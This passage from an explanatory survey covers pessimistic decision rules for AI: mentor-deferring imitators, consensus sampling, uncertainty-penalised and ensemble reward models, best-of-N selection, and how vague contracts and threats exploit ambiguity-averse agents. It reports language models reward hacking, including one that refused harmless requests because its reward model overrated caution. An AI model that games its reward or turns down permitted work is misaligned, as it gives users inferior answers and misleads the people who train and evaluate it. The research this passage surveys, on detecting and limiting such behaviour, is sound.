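where *w* is the prior of the true model. This can be enormous. With two actions, a *w* of one in a million and an α of 10⁻⁸, which gives 99 percent assurance, it is about 5 × 10³¹.

In practice the imitator may ask for help far less often. In a simulation, it learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. It had about half a million models of the human agent and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, roughly 4 percent of the occasions when a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs. If the models had equal priors, the theorem's limit for this problem would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the worst-case bound is a poor guide to typical behaviour. However, the simulated human was very simple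 and was certain to be among the imitator's models.

The imitator has a weaker guarantee when it is used alone, without any reward. An event that would be very unlikely if the human acted the whole time is also unlikely when the imitator acts, even in an environment that never resets. But the upper limit on the event's probability under the imitator shrinks very slowly as its probability under the human falls. Even for a single step with two actions, an α of 0.01 and a *w* of 0.1, the limit is uninformative unless the human's chance of causing the event is below about 10⁻³⁴⁵.

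Both guarantees assume realizability, this time meaning that the agent's set of models includes the true model of the human. The designer must also choose α by estimating the prior probability of that true model, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can't offer general guidance on how to do this. An agent held this close to human behaviour may also miss strategies that no human would think of. Cohen and colleagues hope for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic, rather than the best possible.

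The biggest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator at the scale of a language model, so the researchers could not test their remedy. An obvious shortcut is to train several imitators and take the lowest probability any of them gives. The researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the imitators cover every important hypothesis about the human.

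*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related method that already runs on real models. It requires several models, at least *s* of which are safe, though nobody has to know which. The algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model assigns to that response. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections, it returns nothing.

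The chance of an unsafe response is then at most R times the average chance for the *s* safest models. If two of three models each produce something unsafe one time in 10,000, and R is 10, the risk is at most 1 in 1,000, even if the third model is malicious. No model has to be a correct description of a human. But the method works only when the safe models tend to give the same responses similar probabilities. In the same example, if the average of the two lowest probabilities for each response, summed over all responses, is 0.2, the algorithm returns nothing 11 percent of the time. If the sum is 0.01, it returns nothing 90 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

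## Pessimistic reward estimates for language models

Nobody can yet run the pessimistic imitator at the scale of a language model, but developers can use a cruder form of pessimism. They often score a language model's answers with a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how much people would like each answer. A cautious developer also estimates how wrong each prediction might be, and ranks the answers by

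score = predicted reward − λ × estimated uncertainty

where the developer chooses λ. Suppose one answer has a predicted reward of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.1. With λ at 1, the first scores 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the second wins. With λ below 0.5, the first wins.

If the true reward always lies within the stated uncertainty, the score at λ = 1 is the lowest reward the answer could have. Statisticians call this a *lower confidence bound*, and choosing the answer with the highest bound is a form of maximin.

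An expected-utility maximiser might make the same choice for a different reason. Suppose it knows that answers are worth 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and treats the two uncertainties as the standard deviations of the reward model's errors. If the answers' values and the errors both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule lowers the first estimate to 0.56 and the second to 0.66. An agent can therefore discount high but uncertain scores and still maximise expected utility. The two approaches differ on low scores. Bayes' rule raises a prediction of 0.3 with an uncertainty of 0.5 to 0.47, because the answer is probably closer to average than predicted, while the pessimistic score is −0.2.

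### Learning from fixed records

This kind of pessimism became prominent in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. Suppose a hospital's records cover one standard treatment, used 10,000 times, and 100 rare ones, each used once. The standard treatment has an average benefit of 0.5 and the rare ones have none, but individual results have a standard deviation of 1. The best result among the rare treatments will be about 2.5, so an agent that compares averages will almost certainly recommend a useless treatment.

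Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation. They correct for it by subtracting a penalty from each estimate, which is larger where there are fewer data. If the penalty is 3 divided by the square root of the number of trials, the luckiest rare treatment typically scores −0.5 and the standard one 0.47. The agent then recommends the standard treatment about 97 percent of the time.

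An agent that can experiment often adds a bonus for uncertainty. If it overrates an action, it tries the action and learns of the mistake. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an offline agent cannot correct itself this way, so it needs a penalty instead.

Jin and colleagues' main theorem is easiest to follow for a single choice. Let Γ(a) be the penalty for action *a*, and suppose that no action's estimated reward is wrong by more than its penalty.

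1. An action's score is its estimated value minus Γ(a), so it never exceeds the action's true value.
2. The score is also never more than 2Γ(a) below the true value.
3. The agent picks the action with the highest score. The true value of that action is at least its score, which is at least the score of the best action.
4. The agent therefore loses at most 2Γ(best action).

When the agent makes several choices in a row, the bound becomes twice the total penalty along the path that the best policy would take. The bound doesn't depend on the quality of the data on bad actions. In the hospital example, the agent loses at most 0.06 whenever the penalties cover the errors. But if the hospital had tried the best treatment only once, the bound would be 6, which is useless. An agent like this avoids poorly documented actions even when they are excellent.

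The theorem requires the penalty to be a bound on the error. Jin and colleagues construct such a penalty for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and prove that no method can do much better in those environments. A reward model is in a similar position to the hospital's agent, because it learns from a fixed set of human comparisons and must then judge answers unlike any in that set. But neural networks come with no such error bound, so developers have to estimate the reward model's uncertainty by less reliable means.

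### Ensembles of reward models

An obvious way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Researchers often test this with *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-N sampling makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was under the language model alone, so it resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/N. A larger N raises the chance that one of the answers scores higher than it deserves.

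In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained five small reward models on its preferences, with the same data but different random seeds, and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score is maximin over the five models, and it blocks a hack as long as at least one of them does not score the answer too highly.

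With up to 12,500 answers to choose from per question, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no reward hacking, but the average did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles improved final performance by up to about 70 percent over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced hacking but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

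Later tests with real human preferences were less encouraging. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five separately pretrained networks. Models of the same size were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, but they gave different scores to the answers that optimisation produced. When two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

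Ensembles used this disagreement. In summarising Reddit posts, best-of-N sampling with a single reward model beat the original language model 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble of five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3 percent, and five with different pretraining raised it to 90 percent. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so the figures may be too high. When the researchers used a separate language model as the judge, they found more reward hacking.

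The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy. Using the minimum score didn't help, and overall it did worse than other ways of combining scores. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near their training data but underestimate it further away, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

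Ensembles also take a lot of memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposed reducing both by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other ways to reduce them, such as putting several scoring heads on one shared network or averaging the parameters of several reward models. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members with the same pretraining made more similar errors, so members that share most of a network may agree even when they are wrong.

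### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to measure how unusual an answer is for the reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. Its predictions tend to be poor for answers unlike those, so the prediction error can serve as the penalty. Researchers had long used the same signal to reward agents for exploring unfamiliar situations.

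Yu and colleagues trained the predictor without human labels, using answers that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, generated for training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested best-of-N sampling on new GSM8K questions, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, which covers many kinds of reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at 512, both in percent.

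| Task | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty clearly reduces the damage from a large N. On the two harder tasks, though, the system did best when it picked the most typical-looking answer without using the reward model, which mostly shows that the reward model scored answers poorly there. Only the GSM8K results suggest that combining the reward and the penalty can beat using either alone, and the margin over the penalty alone was about one percentage point.

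In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scored 1,000 answers to a question about laundry and ranked first a long, step-by-step answer that was wrong and didn't state the result in the required format. With the penalty, that answer dropped to 996th place. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. Part of the improvement may therefore come from selecting answers in the expected format, which are easier to mark as correct, rather than from detecting bad reasoning.

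The penalty's weight also affects accuracy. On GSM8K at N = 512, accuracy was 72.5 percent with a weight of 0.2, 81.0 percent with 0.8, and 79.8 percent with the penalty alone. Yu and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this choice, since every weight from 0.6 to 0.8 worked well. But they expect the best weight to depend on the task and on the reward model's reliability, which a developer can't easily judge from the model's scores alone.

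The choice of what to predict made a large difference. When the small network had to predict the output of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's internal activity, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent. But the most accurate predictors led to slightly worse choices of answer, apparently because they could also predict the reward model's activity on strange answers. The prediction error is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't provide the bound on reward error that Jin and colleagues' theorem requires.

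Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-N sampling in a simplified linear model. As N grows, the ratio of the chosen answer's quality to that of the best available answer approaches 1. They assume that the reward model is wrong only about unfamiliar features, and that these features never make an answer better. The second assumption removes the main drawback of pessimism, which is that it penalises good answers for being unusual. Without that assumption, a correct proof by a method that the language model rarely uses could lose to a routine but wrong one.

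### Reward models that give a range

A reward model can also learn to estimate its own uncertainty. Standard reward models learn from people's preferences between pairs of answers, and they predict the probability of each preference from the difference between the two answers' rewards. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the same kind of data to predict a bell curve for each answer, with a mean and a standard deviation. They measured an answer's uncertainty by how much its curve overlaps with those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted 10 times this overlap from the mean.

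They used this reward to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and had GPT-4o-mini judge its answers against GPT-4o's. The table gives each version's peak win rate and the training step at which it occurred. Before training, the win rate was 14.6 percent.

| Reward model | Step of best result | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, average | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
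| Ensemble, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| Probabilistic, overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles and the overlap penalty both delayed the decline, but only the overlap penalty noticeably raised the peak. In examples of reward hacking with the standard version, the language model refused harmless requests, evidently because the reward model overrated caution. Without the penalty, the probabilistic version did about as well as the standard one. With a penalty weight of 50 instead of 10, the language model failed to learn a stable strategy.

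The uncertainty estimates also changed sensibly in two tests. As Sun and colleagues reversed more of the training labels, the estimates rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preferences became the consistent pattern. The estimates were also higher for unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, than for ordinary chat.

Overlap is an odd measure of error, however. Suppose every curve has a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary answer's curve overlaps completely with others that have the same mean, so its penalty is 10. An answer whose mean is 4 points higher than all the others has an overlap of only about 0.14 with them, so its penalty is 1.4 and its lead increases. The penalty counteracts reward hacking only if the reward model also gives the high-scoring answer a wider curve, which it won't do when it is confident in a wrong score.

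### How much search a flawed reward can support

Instead of judging each answer's uncertainty, a developer can limit how hard the system searches for a high reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what this can achieve. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the original language model's answers, or more exactly the square root of the average squared error. Let C measure *coverage*, the average factor by which a good policy makes its own answers more likely than the original model does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for large enough N the regret of best-of-N sampling is at most about

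C/N + ε√N

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term falls with N because the system becomes more likely to find a good answer. The second rises because the system also becomes more likely to find an answer that the reward model overrates. With C at 16 and ε at 0.01, the bound is:

| N | Shortage of good answers | Reward hacking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
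| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Huang and colleagues prove that this decline occurs in some problems and is not just a weakness of the bound. Their pessimistic algorithm achieves a regret of about ε√C, or 0.04 in this example, and no algorithm can guarantee an improvement of more than a constant factor across all problems. Its advantage grows as the reward model improves. If the model's error falls by a factor of 1,000, the best bound for best-of-N sampling falls by a factor of 100, while the bound for the pessimistic algorithm falls by a factor of 1,000.

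The algorithm aims to give each answer a probability equal to

original probability × (predicted reward − cutoff)/β

or 0 if the reward is below the cutoff. The developer chooses β, and the cutoff makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a language model gives an ordinary answer 90 percent of the time, a better one 9 percent and a strange one 1 percent, with predicted rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 1. When β is 0.05, the probabilities become 49, 41 and 11 percent. A KL penalty with the same β would raise the strange answer to 97 percent, because an answer's probability then grows exponentially with its reward instead of in a straight line.

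The algorithm in effect treats answers that the original model rarely gives as the uncertain ones, rather than using a separate estimate of uncertainty. It never makes any answer more than roughly 1/β times as likely as under the original model, so it closely resembles the quantilizer. For a fixed β, its guarantee also holds however large N becomes, so a developer can add computing power without performance falling below a known level. But the best β depends on ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know.

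In experiments with 8,192 answers per question, the pessimistic algorithm's benefit depended on how bad the reward model was. For Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N sampling lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the original model, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9 percent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N sampling raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the pessimistic algorithm by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, even though the researchers reported the best β they tried. They suspect this is because each answer was either right or wrong. In such cases, the theory predicts that best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal. Yu and colleagues argue that the algorithm is too conservative in practice, because it holds back every rare answer to the same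 degree, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it.

A developer who can check some answers properly can set the strength of selection more directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares best-of-N sampling to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both predicted and true rewards to calculate the strength of selection at which true quality stops rising. In one simulation, the predicted reward was misleading only for the top 5 percent of answers. Choosing more randomly among the candidates, at the calculated strength, gave an average true reward about 10 percent higher than best-of-N sampling once N reached about 50. In a more realistic test with Coste and colleagues' data, the tuned methods again stopped near the peak. When a reward model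 always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was not to select at all.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average true quality has at most one peak or trough as selection becomes stronger. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, but that is too general, because if quality rises and falls repeatedly as the predicted reward increases, the average can too. The method is sound in the usual case, where higher predicted rewards mean better answers up to some point and worse ones after that. It also needs trustworthy judgements of quality, which developers use a reward model to replace because they are scarce, although collecting a one-off sample may be feasible.

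### The gap from the idealised agents

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers a list of world models. For every disaster that a computer could detect, the list includes a model in which that disaster ends all reward, so the agent avoids even unprecedented disasters. A penalty on a trained reward model doesn't use such a list, and it lowers an answer's score only if the network that measures uncertainty rates the answer as unusual. A program with a subtle security flaw, written in an ordinary style, may therefore get a high reward and almost no penalty.

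Huang and colleagues' guarantee is rigorous, but it limits the average loss, not the chance of a disaster. Suppose a language model produces a disastrous answer one time in a million, and the reward model wrongly gives it the top score of 1 when it deserves 0. If the reward model is otherwise perfect, this mistake makes ε only 0.001. Best-of-N sampling with 8,192 answers would return the disastrous answer about 0.8 percent of the time. The pessimistic algorithm with β at 0.05 would return it at most about twice in 100,000 questions. That is a great improvement, but a system that answers a million questions a day could still give 20 disastrous answers a day. The theory also treats each one as a loss of 1, the same as a merely useless answer.

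Training against a penalised reward creates a further problem because the penalised reward is still a proxy. Reinforcement learning will favour answers that the reward model overrates and whose uncertainty the penalty underestimates. Best-of-N sampling chooses from only N answers, but a long training run may find many more of these overrated answers. The tests described here used small language models, and a more capable model might be better at finding such answers.

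None of these methods refers the question to a person when every answer looks doubtful. When Huang and colleagues' algorithm rejects all its candidates, it returns a new answer from the original model. A developer could instead set a minimum score and send the question to a person whenever no answer reaches it. The system would then be more like the agents that defer to a mentor, but it would still depend on the uncertainty estimate to determine when help is needed.

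## How other parties can exploit an ambiguity-averse agent

Training can uncover flaws in a pessimistic agent's estimates of its own uncertainty by accident, but an opponent who knows the agent's decision rule can look for them on purpose. The dealer who ran the money pump needed several trades, but an employer, a seller or a blackmailer may need the agent to make only one choice, if they can control what it doesn't know when it chooses.

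### Vague contracts

Suppose a contractor can do a job in three ways. The first always leads to outcome x, the second always leads to outcome y, and the third leads to x or y with equal probability. The first two cost the contractor nothing, and the third costs 1. The employer wants the contractor to choose the third but sees only the outcome, so it can base payment only on the outcome.

No single contract can make the costly action the agent's best choice. If the employer pays *a* for x and *b* for y, the free actions earn *a* and *b*, while the costly one earns their average minus 1. The average is never higher than the larger of *a* and *b*, so one of the free actions always earns more.

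The employer can instead announce that it will pay 2.2 for one of the outcomes and nothing for the other, without revealing which. These are the contractor's expected gains:

| | Employer pays for x | Employer pays for y | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free action leading to x | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Free action leading to y | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Costly action | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coin toss between the free actions | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

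A contractor that uses maxmin expected utility and doesn't think of tossing a coin takes the costly action. An expected-utility maximiser would not, because it values the offer the same as a single contract that pays the average of the two payment rules, weighted by whatever probabilities it gives them, and no single contract would induce it to take that action.

Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023) develop the general theory in *Ambiguous Contracts*. They assume that payments can't be negative, that the agent uses maxmin expected utility, and that every payment rule costs the employer the same if the agent does what the employer wants. Here that cost is 1.1. If one rule were cheaper, the agent could infer that the employer would always use it, so the threat to use the other would not be credible. They prove that the employer loses nothing by keeping the costs equal.

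In the small case, the employer gets the costly action but has no obvious use for it, since a free action would do at least as well on average. In another of their examples, rescaled here and turned into a sales job, the employer profits. A salesperson can work in the north or the south at a personal cost of 25 and has an even chance of making a sale there. Working in both costs 75 and guarantees one sale, which is equally likely to be in either region. Each sale is worth 200 to the company.

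The best ordinary contract pays 100 for a sale in either region. The salesperson works in both and gains 25 after costs, and the company keeps 100. If the company instead offers 150 for a sale in one region without revealing which, someone who works in only one region may choose the wrong one and lose 25. Working in both earns 75 on average whichever region pays, which just covers the cost. The salesperson then gains nothing on average, and the company keeps 125.

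The employer's gain can be much larger. Dütting and colleagues prove that if no outcome is a loss for the employer, a vague contract can earn it up to *n* − 1 times as much as the best ordinary one, where *n* is the number of actions open to the agent. If some outcomes are losses, the ratio has no limit. But the best vague contract may need as many as *n* − 1 payment rules, and *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) proves that leaving out one can halve the employer's profit.

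Dütting and colleagues use a list of possible payment rules to model contracts with loosely worded bonuses, such as a university's promise of promotion for an "exemplary" research record. Their theorems show that an employer could profit from such wording, but not that employers choose it for that reason.

The trick also requires strong ambiguity aversion. Suppose the contractor uses the weighted rule, with a weight *w* on the worst case. The employer must then offer at least 1/(*w* − 0.5) instead of 2. If *w* is 0.6, the employer must offer 10, and so pays 5 on average to induce an action that costs the contractor 1. If *w* is 0.5 or less, no offer of this kind works. Dembo and colleagues found that people's weights were typically just above 0.5, so exploiting most people this way would cost much more than exploiting an artificial agent built to use the full maxmin rule.

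Vagueness sometimes helps the agent. In one of Dütting and colleagues' examples, it makes a more productive action possible, which raises the employer's profit from 3 to 4 and the agent's gain from 0 to 0.2. Lang and Wasser (2026) similarly find that ambiguous information about a product can benefit the buyer as well as the seller.

An agent can protect itself by accepting only contracts that pay a fixed share of the revenue. Whatever the agent does, its worst case is then the lowest share the employer might use, so it can act as if that were the contract, and the employer gains nothing by being vague. Dütting and colleagues prove that an employer cannot gain from vagueness within a class of contracts exactly when, of any two contracts in the class, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome. Adding a base salary can break this condition. For example, a salary of 10 plus a tenth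 of the revenue pays more than a plain 30 percent share when revenue is low and less when it is high.

### When a coin toss helps

The contractor in the small case can do far better by tossing a coin between the free actions. It has an even chance of producing whichever outcome the employer pays for, so it expects 1.1 under either rule and bears no cost. Raiffa made the same argument about Ellsberg's urns. Dütting and colleagues prove that if the agent can randomise over its actions, then for any vague contract there is an ordinary one that leads to the same behaviour and the same payoffs for both sides, so the employer gains nothing by being vague. A salesperson who tosses a coin to choose a region expects to gain 12.5, so the company has to go back to paying 100 for a sale.

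This works only if the employer commits to a payment rule before it can learn how the coin landed. If it could wait, it would pay for y whenever the coin selected the action leading to x, so the toss would be worth nothing in the worst case.

As with the bet on the finished tennis match, the agent must also act on the result of the coin toss. An agent that reconsiders after the toss switches to the costly action, and if it foresees this, it has no reason to toss the coin. *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade, 2022) studies agents with this limitation, whose preferences stay the same when they learn the result of an independent random draw. Dütting and colleagues say that this assumption fits the agents their vague contracts exploit.

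An agent that keeps to its plan doesn't have this problem. An infra-Bayesian agent, for example, would stick with the free action after the toss. Bade reports in an earlier draft that when ambiguity-averse players are fully consistent over time, their games have the same equilibria as games between ordinary Bayesian players.

### Messages that create ambiguity

Randomising is no help against a scheme that Bose and Renou (2011), in *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices*, devised. It uses a message to make an agent's beliefs ambiguous just before the agent chooses. They illustrate it with an urn of 90 balls, of which 60 carry one mark and 30 another. Call the marks "high" and "low". A player can choose between two bets on a ball drawn at random:

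| | High | Low | Expected utility before the message | Worst case after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady bet | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Risky bet | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The player knows the odds and prefers the risky bet. Before she chooses, the designer shows her a card that is red or blue. She knows that one colour always means high and the other always means low, but not which is which. Whichever colour she sees, the ball is certainly high under one reading of the card and certainly low under the other. If she updates the distribution for each reading separately, she switches to the steady bet. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets doesn't help, because both pay less when the ball is low, so neither makes up for the other's losses.

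This is dilation, as in the matching-coins example, but someone has caused it on purpose. In Bose and Renou's theory, the steady bet corresponds to telling the designer the truth and the risky bet to lying. They prove that a seller with two or more buyers can use such messages to take the entire gain from trade, even if the buyers start with precise beliefs about one another.

Normally a buyer who values the goods highly can pretend not to and pay less, so a seller has to leave such buyers some of the gain to get them to tell the truth. In Bose and Renou's scheme, honest buyers pay exactly what the goods are worth to them. A buyer would gain by pretending only if the other buyers placed a low value on the goods, because otherwise the seller sells everything to the others. The scheme's message leads each buyer to consider it possible that another buyer certainly values the goods highly. In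 the worst case, lying then gains a buyer no more than honesty does, which is nothing, and the theory assumes that indifferent buyers tell the truth.

Bose and Renou point out that the scheme can achieve more than an ordinary one only if the agents' preferences are inconsistent over time. A player who kept to her original plan would take the risky bet after either card. A rectangular set of priors would stop her from changing her mind, but it wouldn't protect her. If she expected to see the card, the set would have to include a distribution in which the ball is low whatever the colour, so she would choose the steady bet from the start, as the designer wanted.

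Sellers can also be vague about the rules of the sale. Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2017), in *The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms*, prove that a seller can profit by hiding some features of a selling procedure it has already committed to. They show that if the buyer's valuation can be any number in a range, the best such procedure extracts the buyer's whole gain. As Bose and Renou note, this work considers only buyers who don't randomise, so it is less clear that the procedure would succeed against buyers who do.

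### Threats

A vague threat can work against several parties at once. *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity* (Sass, 2013) analyses a peace negotiation between two small countries and a superpower. If both countries choose peace, everyone gets a payoff of 4. If war breaks out, the superpower can't tell who started it but can punish one country. A country that starts a war gets 9 if the superpower punishes the other country and 0 if it is punished itself.

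To deter a small country, the superpower must punish it with a probability of at least 5/9. It can punish only one of the two countries, so no single pair of probabilities deters both. War breaks out in the game's only Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The average payoff is then 4.5 for each small country and 0.5 for the superpower.

If the superpower leaves it completely unclear whom it would punish, the worst case for each country is that it will certainly be punished. Sass shows that peace is then an equilibrium. Tossing a coin between war and peace doesn't help either country, since peace is worth 4 for sure and war may be worth nothing. The superpower gains 3.5 from being vague, and each small country loses 0.5. Most people would welcome this result, but a blackmailer could use the same method.

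In these results, the agent's uncertainty is either given or created by the opponent through a stated procedure. An opponent might also plant evidence to add a new scenario to the agent's set of priors. *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World*, an informal essay, argues that once a government is known to plan for the worst case, an adversary can make it spend heavily by spreading rumours or planting a document.

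Suppose a port authority asks ten analysts for the probability of an attack that would cost 1,000. Extra inspections would prevent it but cost 30. All ten put the probability at 1 percent, so the authority doesn't inspect. Then a forged document convinces one analyst that the probability is 5 percent. If the authority uses maxmin expected utility over the ten estimates, it now inspects, because doing nothing could have an expected cost of 50. The forger therefore needs to fool only the most gullible analyst. If the authority instead averages the estimates, the probability rises only to 1.4 percent, for an expected cost of 14, and it still doesn't inspect.

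The arithmetic is certain once the agent's estimates are fixed. The claim that an opponent can change those estimates is informal, and it depends on how the agent chooses its set of probability distributions, which the axioms for maxmin expected utility don't specify. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a definite rule for choosing its set. With β at 0.95, an opponent who can push the posterior probability of a false disaster above 5 percent makes the agent plan as carefully as if the disaster were nearly certain. The agent may still defer to its mentor, which limits the harm if the mentor isn't fooled too.

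An agent that follows Bewley's unanimity rule is harder to manipulate into acting. If the authority's status quo is not to inspect, it starts inspecting only when all ten analysts' estimates favour inspection, so the forger would have to fool all of them. But misleading one analyst is enough to stop such an agent from doing something useful.

### Improbable promises

Expected-utility maximisers can also be exploited. A stranger asks for 10 and promises a million in return. If the agent puts the chance that the stranger will pay at 1 in 50,000, the promise has an expected value of 20, so the agent hands over the money. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents it as a dialogue with a victim whose utility has no upper limit. The stranger can always persuade such a victim by promising more, if the probability stays fixed.

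A maxmin agent is much harder to tempt. If it considers every probability from 0 to 1 in 10,000 that the stranger will keep the promise, then in the worst case the stranger pays nothing. The agent therefore values handing over the money at −10, however large the promise. A promise can tempt the agent only if every distribution in its set gives the promise some chance of being kept.

Threats reverse the comparison, because the maxmin agent gives in to smaller threats than the expected-utility maximiser does. Suppose the stranger threatens a loss of 200,000 unless the agent pays 10. The expected-utility maximiser calculates an expected loss of 4 from refusing, so it refuses. The maxmin agent uses the highest probability it considers possible, which makes the expected loss 20, so it pays. A large enough threat would work on both agents.

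An expected-utility maximiser can resist mugging without changing its decision rule. Its utility can have upper and lower limits, or, as *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes, its probabilities can shrink as the stakes grow. If the chance that the stranger will deliver is never more than 5 divided by the amount at stake, no promise or threat is worth more than 5, and the agent keeps its 10. The same limit would protect a maxmin agent only if every distribution in its set obeyed it, because a single exception would be enough for a threat to succeed.

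A maxmin agent can also resist if it takes equally seriously the danger that paying might bring on the loss, perhaps by attracting a worse blackmailer. If the highest probability of the loss in the agent's set is the same whether it pays or refuses, the worst case of paying is worse by the 10 it hands over, so it refuses. But it must then also refuse to pay when a threat is genuine, unless it can judge which of the two dangers is more likely.
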